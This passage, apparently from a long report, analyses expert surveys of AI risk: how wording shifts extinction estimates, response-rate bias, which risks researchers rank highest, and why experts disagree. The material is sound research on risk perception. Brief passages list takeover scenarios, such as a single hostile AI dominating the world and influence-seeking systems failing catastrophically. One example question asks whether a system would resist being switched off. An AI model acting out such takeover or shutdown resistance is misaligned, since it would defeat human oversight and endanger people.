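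### How much the wording matters

To calculate the dates in the table of rounds, the team collects three pairs of a year and a probability from each person, for instance a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and averages the curves. The date in the table is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

In 2024 that year was 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two dates should be almost the same, because occupations are made of tasks and a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, but they are 56 years apart. The gap was 69 years in 2023 and more than 60 in both 2016 and 2022.

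Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about the jobs hardest to automate will probably choose a later year. Also, only the question on tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

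Definitions also change when other people report the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, rightly treats the 69-year gap as a warning about framing. But it describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much easier standard than doing every task better and more cheaply. Under the easier standard, the gap hardly looks like a contradiction, because we would expect machines to manage most professions long before they manage all of them.

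A smaller change to the question also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents in which year the chance of an event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely the event was by certain fixed years. In 2023 the group asked for years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the group asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Researchers should not quote either figure as what experts believe. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, combines the answers on tasks and occupations into one estimate, partly because the press had reported the earlier date far more often than the later one.

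The largest framing effect comes from members of the public. In a study of existential risk, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates to estimate the chance of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of almost a million.

AI researchers might do the same, in which case a "5%" could stand for something far smaller. Grace makes a fairly good argument that this is unlikely. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. People who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or slightly higher numbers than people who had not. Still, nobody has asked AI researchers the lightning version of the question at scale, though it would be cheap to do so.

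### Who gets asked

Karger's estimates come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, usually without special knowledge of the subject. The table compares the tournament's results with those of AI Impacts and of a poll of people who work on existential risk.

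| Group | Year | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists in nuclear and biological risk | 2022 | The same | 2% |
| Specialists in AI | 2022 | The same | 3% |
| 15 specialists in existential risk generally | 2022 | The same | 4.75% |
| Authors at AI venues | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% |
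| Authors at AI venues | 2024 | The same | 10% |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

Everyone in the tournament forecast the same event by the same date, so the difference between groups must come from the forecasters themselves. The AI specialists' median was eight times the superforecasters'. However, there were few AI specialists, and the 95% confidence interval for their median runs from 0.49% to 10%, slightly overlapping the superforecasters' interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Even without the highest 5% and lowest 5%, they ranged from below one in a million to 37%.

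Readers have different reasons to trust the two groups. The specialists know the technology, and the superforecasters have shown that they can give sensible probabilities for questions that resolve within a few months or years. But no one has a forecasting record on questions about extinction.

The February 2026 poll is the easiest to misuse. The people invited were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who were attending a summit on the subject. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34%, apparently for extinction from any cause, not only AI. They have thought about the problem more than almost anyone, but most of them chose their careers because they consider the risk large, so we can't separate the effect of their expertise from the effect of selection. The poll is useful as a record of what the AI safety community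 thinks, but it tells us little about opinion outside that community.

The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was self-selected in the same way. Before the event, its average answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts' general version was 50.5%, three times the AI researchers' average in 2023. The adapted question included a phrase about unimpeded development, so the choice of audience doesn't explain all of the difference.

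The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public for concrete forecasts and tracks their accuracy over time. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. That would be more than 800 million deaths but far short of extinction, so the results do not belong in the table above. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that Bloomberg considers the institute's work the best attempt at an answer it knows of. Bloomberg itself concluded that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that it probably won't, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

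Questions that don't ask for a probability give different results again. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, 72% were optimistic about where AI would end up. When University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers to name their main worry in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible with a median estimate of 10%, because a person can think a disaster quite possible without it being one of their main worries.

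### The objections, and Grace's replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He objected that many questions came from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction, and that some told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which not every researcher expects.

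He is right about the long-run question, but the three versions of the extinction question contain no such assumption, and their medians were at least as high. The complaint about viewpoint is stronger. Asking several times about extinction suggests the idea to people who might never have raised it. Grace points out that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was mentioned even as an example, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Half of researchers gave extinction at least a 10% chance, while 3% named it unprompted. This difference suggests that being asked about extinction creates some of the concern researchers report, or at least brings it to mind.

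Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, two funders of work on existential risk, paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace replies that she has little incentive to please anyone because money for this kind of work is easy to find. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, which reduces bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 reducing a bias only to reintroduce it as a favour. I find this convincing about deliberate distortion, but less so about the worry that funders support people who already share their outlook, which then shapes which questions seem worth asking. The best safeguard is that the team has published its questions and anonymised data, so critics can reanalyse them.

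In 2023, 15% of the people invited answered, and in 2024 about 10% did. University College London's survey got 4%. Grace cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26% and surveys of more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. The 2023 and 2024 rates are therefore normal for large surveys, but the samples could still be biased.

In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 42% gave it a lower chance. If the first group had been about 1.4 times as likely as the second to answer the invitation, it would make up only half of the people invited, and the true median could fall below 5%. Response rates can differ by that much. Women answered at about two thirds of the average rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates answered at 84% of the average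 rate and gave higher risk estimates than others, so correcting for them would raise the median.

Grace has several reasons to doubt that worry about AI led people to take the survey. The invitation did not mention risk. About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few sceptics can have quit over the questions on extinction. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many AI safety researchers the sample can contain.

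Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about those effects. Their median estimate for extinction or a similar outcome was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have answered the survey out of interest in the subject. This doesn't rule out the opposite bias, since sceptics may have recognised the organisers and deleted the email. In 2024 the team asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons, and only 12 replied. Two of them feared that such research would have harmful consequences, such as drawing attention away from present problems to long-term risks.

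In 2019 a team outside AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML a similar long-run question. About 20% answered, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, lower than the 5% AI Impacts found. The difference could reflect the year, the wording or who replied. Together, the results suggest that a median in the low single figures was normal before ChatGPT, and that 5% is not a precise measurement.

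The last objection goes beyond survey methods. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, so that someone can prove or disprove them. A 10% chance of extinction is not falsifiable, since it is consistent with the world surviving. Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable but uses them more narrowly, to show that some people who work on AI are worried and to inform decisions that people will base on guesses anyway. A government that chooses to do nothing about extinction is also relying on an estimate of the risk. I think Grace is right, provided nobody uses the 10% in a calculation as though it were a measured rate.

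### Reading a number about extinction

The most useful check is which event a percentage refers to, and by when. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives two 10% figures. One is Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI could kill all humans, perhaps within a decade. The other comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a bad enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. NDTV also presents the second figure as a single chance for AI as a whole, but the paper's experts judged that each of 18 separate risks had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed.

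Time limits are misreported just as easily. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The opening summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "this decade", which ends about six years sooner. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years means about 1% a year, and 10% over a hundred years about 0.1%. A percentage with no date, like the one from AI Impacts' general version, can't be converted to a yearly risk.

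Hubinger and Hinton also speak only for themselves. Their estimates can deserve more weight than a survey's if their reasons are good, which readers can judge by reading those reasons.

For the latest survey, in December 2024, AI Impacts asked people who had published at six leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at any time in the future. About a tenth of them answered. Their median estimate was 10%, with a quarter giving 1% or less and a quarter giving 25% or more. Shortening this to "AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction" leaves out the response rate, the spread of answers, the open-ended time frame and the outcomes other than extinction, all of which affect what the number means. The date also matters because these researchers answered before any of the AI incidents of 2026.

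## Asking AI researchers which risks matter most

A researcher may put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% and still name fraud or lost jobs as the risk that matters most. The same person can call ten different disasters probable, but when they rank risks by priority, one can only move up if another moves down.

Besides likelihood, people also weigh how bad a harm would be, how soon it would come, who would suffer and whether anyone could prevent it. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranks 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security by their "promise", meaning importance multiplied by tractability (how readily work would make progress). A problem that experts score 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, for a total of 10, would rank below a less important one scored 3 and 4, for a total of 12. The international standard for risk management, ISO 31000, instead weighs the size of a harm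 by its likelihood, which could easily reverse the order.

### What researchers write when nobody gives them a list

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank box for the answer (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team took 43,325 AI papers that researchers had posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, listed the 165,226 authors, and wrote to a random 99,516 of them, offering no payment.

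Their analysis covers 4,260 people, about 4% of those they invited. The response rate they report, 7.6%, matches the share who began the survey, not the share analysed. They invited a broader group than AI Impacts did, including people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and 81% were men. Respondents worked in 92 countries, but the survey was only in English.

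Of the 4,260 people, 3,718 wrote an answer in the box. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. Each answer then got up to three labels. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Ananya Karanam, the team's main coder, describes reading thousands of answers and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. These are some of the results.

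| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| The public misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| No worry at all | 1.4% |

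No single worry was shared by close to a majority of the researchers. More of them worried about hype than about extinction, and 1% worried that progress might stall. Existential risk came 16th, but rankings in the middle of the table mean little. Existential risk was only 1.1 percentage points behind bias, in eighth place, and each share has a margin of error of about 0.6 points.

The order also depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. Besides existential risk, they had separate labels for alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified worries about safety, and human disempowerment. These five labels add up to 12%, which would top the table. But some answers carried more than one label (the shares for all categories sum to about 137%), so the group's true share is between 4% and 12%. Other worries can be merged too, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse,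 overuse or uncritical use of AI.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as normal technology and worry about how people will use it. The answers only partly support this. One respondent dismissed rogue superintelligence and named criminals, armies and profit-hungry companies instead. But Karanam notes that few of those who wrote about misuse said what kind they meant. "Misuse" could mean a student cheating or someone engineering a virus.

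### The same people with a list in front of them

The UCL team also showed respondents a list of possible harms, taken from a survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, and let them tick several. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of personal data without consent, 59% cybercrime and 47% a loss of social contact. The public had the same top three, but its fourth choice was worse customer service.

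Misinformation got 9% in the blank box and 77% on the list from the same group of people. The 77% accept that the harm is real, while the 9% put it first. A report could cite this survey to say that most AI researchers are worried about misinformation, or that fewer than one in ten are.

Researchers and the public agreed less about the benefits. Only 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public. More than a third of the public, but fewer than 1% of researchers, expected AI to have no positive effect on people's lives. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from all over the world, though those in Britain gave similar answers to the rest.

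Researchers' answers varied by gender and employer. Women named bias twice as often as men (8% against 4%). Researchers in companies named hype more often than others did (7% against 4%) and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%). Almost none of them named the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers. Researchers in industry and academia named existential risk about equally often.

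Researchers' answers varied more with their beliefs about AGI than with their employers. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. In the first group, 2% named hype, compared with 10% in the second.

With 51 categories and five ways of dividing the sample, the team could have made about 250 such comparisons, and about 12 would have passed its significance test by chance. The differences over hype and the environment are much too unlikely to be explained this way, but the difference over jobs is less certain.

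A majority also agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. The full survey report, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), lists concern about who sets research agendas among its main findings.

### A panel of risk specialists

The 272 experts in the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* were a much narrower group. To qualify, they needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. All but three had the work experience. The Delphi team invited 826 people directly or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Of those who gave an employer, 45% worked at a university and nine worked at a leading AI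 company.

The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They saw one another's comments below a summary written by an AI model, and the wording of those summaries may have influenced a few revisions.

They rated 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that groups 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists.

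| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of consensus reality, where people no longer share basic facts |
| Malicious use | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
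| People's dealings with AI | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Society, economy and environment | Power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; devaluing of human effort; competitive dynamics, or racing between developers or states; governance failure; environmental harm |
| Failures and limits of AI systems | AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones (misalignment); dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; risks from several AI systems interacting |

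The list mixes harms, such as loss of privacy, with causes of harm, such as governance failure. Some entries also overlap. For example, an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities".

### How the panel measured severity

Each expert judged only risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030. The levels had definitions for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

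| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
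| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The Delphi team first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left a gap between levels 4 and 5, so a loss of $50 billion has no place on the scale. The columns for financial loss and deaths also don't match well. If a loss of $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths, a life is worth $100,000, which is very low.

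Financial loss is also by far the easiest way for a risk to reach the top of the scale. One participant doubted that practical measures could keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. That comes to $100 billion over five years, so an expert who added up the years could call it a catastrophe. Losses that large would be serious, but few people who read a headline about catastrophic AI risk will think of discrimination in hiring and lending.

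The mean severity is the sum of each level multiplied by its share of the points. An expert who gives the five levels 5%, 10%, 30%, 35% and 20% gets 3.55, the same as one who gives them 0%, 0%, 55%, 35% and 10%, although the second thinks catastrophe half as likely. The two middle columns below therefore have to be read separately. The experts answered first assuming that nobody adds new safeguards against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts.

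| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These five risks have the highest mean severity, and their means are nearly equal. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but the 95% intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and false information (8.9% to 18.1%) still overlap.

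### Eighteen risks above 10%

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years without new safeguards. These probabilities can't simply be added up, because the chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how closely the risks are linked. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If they were so closely linked that the others caused a catastrophe only when the likeliest one did, it would be about 21%, the estimate for the likeliest risk alone. The Delphi team didn't ask the experts for a combined probability and expects the risks to be correlated.

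The 10% threshold is also arbitrary, and the team acknowledges that small changes in the definitions could move individual risks above or below it. Even with practical efforts to reduce them, all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more, and dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation stayed above 10%.

The probabilities may well be too high. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Also, only experts who work on a risk rated it, and their number ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. The team says its figures agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which would count 20% as consistent with 2%.

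The results have two further limits for governments. The Delphi team described "practical efforts" in a single sentence, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a voluntary code. They also didn't ask which measures would work. A severe risk that nobody can reduce calls for a different response from a moderate one that a cheap rule would fix, but the severity ranking doesn't show which risks can be reduced.

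### What the top three concerns reveal

All 272 experts, whatever their speciality, could also pick up to three of the 24 risks that most concerned them over the next five years. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have been picked by about 34 people (12.5%). Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 73 people (26.8%). Chance would rarely move a risk more than four percentage points from 12.5%, so the panel clearly had preferences.

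Still, 199 of the 272 experts left the leading risk, weapons and cyberattacks, out of their top three. That risk scores 16 on a scale where 0 is the result expected from random choice and 100 means every expert put it in their top three.

Power centralisation came next with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities with 21.6% each. Only 14 people separated first place from fifth. Disinformation and loss of consensus reality are closely related, and between 22% and 44% of experts chose at least one of them, so a list that merged the two might well have put the combined risk first.

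The risks rank differently by concern than by severity. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity but wasn't among the top five concerns, perhaps because people worry more about accidents than about the competition that leads to them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity.

Part of the explanation is that different people answered each question. Only experts on overreliance rated its severity, while all 272 respondents could name it as a concern, and people may pick risks outside their field because they hear about them often. The questions also differed, since overreliance may weaken people's judgement and their ties with others, and none of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale covers that directly.

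Some experts also gave weight to harms that are already happening. One chose unequal performance across groups, loss of consensus reality and fraud because all three were under way and could get worse without a technical breakthrough. An expert with this view can accept every number in the severity table and still have different priorities.

### Who should act, and who is exposed

The panel agreed much more about who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it than about the risks themselves. Experts rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on both questions for each risk. The Delphi team counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (The supplement gives 50% for the second condition.) For example, if 62 of 100 experts say 5, 30 say 4 and eight say 3, the median is 5 and the rating counts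 as a consensus. The team didn't apply any such rule to severity.

When the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of ratings met the rule, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". The rule itself produces some of that gap, because a median of 5 means that at least half of the experts answered 5, which is almost enough to meet the second condition. But the first condition is harder to meet at the top of the scale, because only answers of 4 and 5 are within a point of 5, whereas 2, 3 and 4 are all within a point of 3. When the panel reached a consensus that a group was extremely vulnerable, at least nine in ten experts had rated it 4 or 5.

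The experts considered AI users and people affected by AI decisions highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but at most moderately responsible for addressing them. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable, and information, national security and finance the most exposed sectors of the economy.

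One participant who put the main responsibility on developers compared AI to social media, where individuals spread falsehoods but the platforms are the best place to intervene. Another disagreed, comparing AI to a knife and arguing that manufacturers would end up making blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings. The Delphi team thinks most disagreement about vulnerability is factual, so better evidence could settle it, while most disagreement about responsibility is about values.

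The UCL survey supports the panel's view of developers. Two thirds of its respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their effects in the world. The respondents were researchers of all kinds, not just risk specialists, and three quarters of them worked in universities. They might have answered differently if the question had named their own work. Even so, experts largely agree on who should deal with the risks, though they disagree about which risk comes first, so agreement doesn't always weaken as claims move from fact to recommendation.

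### How 3% and 10% can both be right

In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. In the UCL survey five months earlier, 3.4% of respondents named existential risk as their main worry. These figures are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about another risk.

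The simplest reason is that the UCL question let respondents name only one main worry. In the AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers put the chance at 25% or more. If everyone who named existential risk first came from a similarly worried quarter, the 3.4% overall would mean that about one in seven of that quarter did so. The rest of the field could think extinction quite possible and still name another worry first.

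Prompting also affects the answers. In the UCL survey, misinformation got nearly nine times as many mentions when it appeared on a list as when respondents answered an open question. If listing existential risk had the same effect, about 30% would tick it. This is only an illustration, since rarer worries may gain more or less from a list than common ones, but it shows that an unprompted 3% doesn't rule out wider concern.

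The Delphi study found the same pattern within a single panel. Its experts gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody added safeguards, but it was not among their top five concerns. Only those with relevant expertise judged the probability, so the two results come from overlapping but not identical groups. Still, the panelists work on AI risk, and most of them had other priorities.

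The surveys differed in other ways that probably matter less. The AI Impacts question had no time limit, so it covered disasters centuries away, whereas people tend to worry about the near future. AI Impacts also surveyed a more selective group than the UCL team did. The teams had different outlooks too. AI Impacts studies the long-run effects of AI. The UCL team works on science and society, and objects that asking for such probabilities treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future. The team presents its own result as a corrective to talk of extinction.

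Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. That criticism is fair for the general question, but Grace and colleagues also asked specifically about extinction through loss of control and got slightly higher answers, so vagueness can't explain the high numbers.

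If researchers ranked risks by likelihood multiplied by harm, anyone who gave extinction a real 10% chance would put it first, since a tenth of eight billion lives outweighs nearly any other expected loss. Very few do. Perhaps they don't mean their 10% literally, as critics of the survey suspect. Or perhaps they take "worries you" to mean what they see at work, or what they think they could change. Asking the same researchers how likely extinction is and which risks worry them, and then asking them to explain their answers, would do much to explain the mismatch.

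Until then, each figure supports a limited claim. The 3.4% is good evidence that existential risk is not what most AI researchers think of first, but not that the other 96.6% dismiss it. The 10% is evidence that many researchers take the possibility seriously, though it doesn't establish that they want governments to deal with it before fraud or unemployment.

### Disagreement among safety specialists

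People who do put existential risk first might be expected to agree at least on what they fear. In August 2020, 75 of 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, or working independently, answered a survey on that question, and the results came out in 2021. They had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and estimate the probability of each of these scenarios:

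- a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world;
- many AI systems, which training has accidentally taught to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are powerful enough;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future;
- AI makes a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe;
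- someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median answer for each scenario lay between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Although the medians were similar, many respondents did not spread their probability evenly. Nearly two thirds gave at least three of the scenarios 10% or less each, and every scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more.

Few respondents felt sure, and their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain). Of the respondents, 69% said they now gave the scenario of a single hostile system a lower probability than when they entered the field. The first three scenarios, in which AI systems themselves take power from people, together had a median of 50%, so even specialists attributed only about half of the risk to them.

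That survey was small and came before ChatGPT, so its percentages are out of date, but the disagreement has persisted. Five years later, the Delphi panel was most divided over the probability of catastrophe, particularly from misalignment, dangerous capabilities, power centralisation and harm to AI systems themselves. Unlike cybercrime, none of these four has a record of losses that experts can start from.

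## Finding out why the experts disagree

One researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 25%. They may mean different things by "catastrophe", expect different kinds of AI to be built, or disagree about how the same systems would behave. The numbers alone are not enough to tell which, and how to resolve the disagreement depends on its cause. The two researchers could quickly agree on a definition, but they may have to wait years to learn whose forecast was better. Waiting won't resolve a disagreement that comes from caring about different things.

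### Five kinds of premise

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first posted December 2025) breaks an argument down into five kinds of premise. The examples in the table are illustrative, and the last column follows the paper's advice.

| Kind of premise | A dispute about AI that could turn on it | What could narrow the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Is it a catastrophe if people survive but lose all power? | Agreeing on the wording |
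| Present fact | How many frauds now involve AI? | Collecting data |
| Forecast | Will AI outperform people at nearly all work by 2050? | Waiting, and checking who was right |
| Cause | Would a system with a harmless goal still resist being switched off? | Experiments |
| Value | Does a small chance of extinction matter more than certain harm to workers now? | Negotiation |

People can also give different numbers when they know the same things. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a die to show how. Suppose you know that one face has a star and two are blank, but you haven't seen the other three. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, you might say 1/6, counting only the face you know has one. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say 4/6, counting every face that could have one.

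CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from this kind of ignorance and much less from chance. A researcher who counts only demonstrated dangers will give a lower risk estimate than one who counts every danger that nobody has ruled out, and a survey will record the difference as disagreement.

### Unsure, or sure of different things

Experts' forecasts can be spread out because each expert is unsure, or because each is confident of a different answer. The Forecasting Research Institute measures both in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds.

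On many questions, each expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure with a 25% chance that the result will fall below it, and a high figure with a 25% chance that the result will exceed it. The team fits a curve to each expert's three numbers and then blends all the curves into one. It measures the spread of the blend by its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The variance has two parts:

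total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their average forecasts

Two hypothetical experts, Ana and Ben, forecast what percentage of work hours will involve AI in 2030. The figure after each ± sign is the standard deviation of that person's forecast.

| Case | Ana | Ben | Their own uncertainty | Disagreement between them | Share due to their own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
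| Both a little unsure, and some way apart | 20 ± 10 | 40 ± 10 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Sure of different things | 20 ± 2 | 40 ± 2 | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Very unsure, and close together | 28 ± 14 | 32 ± 14 | 196 | 4 | 98% |

If Ana and Ben confidently hold conflicting views, at least one of them is badly wrong, and they should compare their reasons. If their views are similar and both are very unsure, comparing reasons will achieve little because they already agree about how much they don't know, so they need better data.

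The real panel's results are close to those in the first row. Across the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. For the public, 37% came from people's own uncertainty.

The panel's forecast of the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 is an example of an even split. The median expert said 18%, a quarter said 9% or less, and a quarter said 30% or more. The typical expert's own range was almost the same, from 9% to 28%. So many experts who seem to be on opposite sides would not be very surprised if the other side turned out to be right, though some would be. One panelist wrote of a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the scenario of rapid progress "unhinged".

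The experts' professions explain little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. The groups were fairly small, so the study could have missed modest differences.

The even split applies to things that someone will eventually measure, such as work hours and drug sales. The questions didn't cover extinction, so the finding can't be extended to it. The split also depends on the shape of the curves the team fitted, especially at the extremes.

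The split also cannot reveal a mistake that most experts share. In mid-2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier. Most experts on both sides of the median had expected slower progress.

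### Tools or agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field, a fellow on an AI safety programme in Cambridge, looked for the beliefs behind people's estimates of P(doom), slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of them authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 answered. He asked how far they agreed with nine common objections and beliefs, taken from another researcher's interviews with AI experts. The table gives the average responses to five of these, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

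| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
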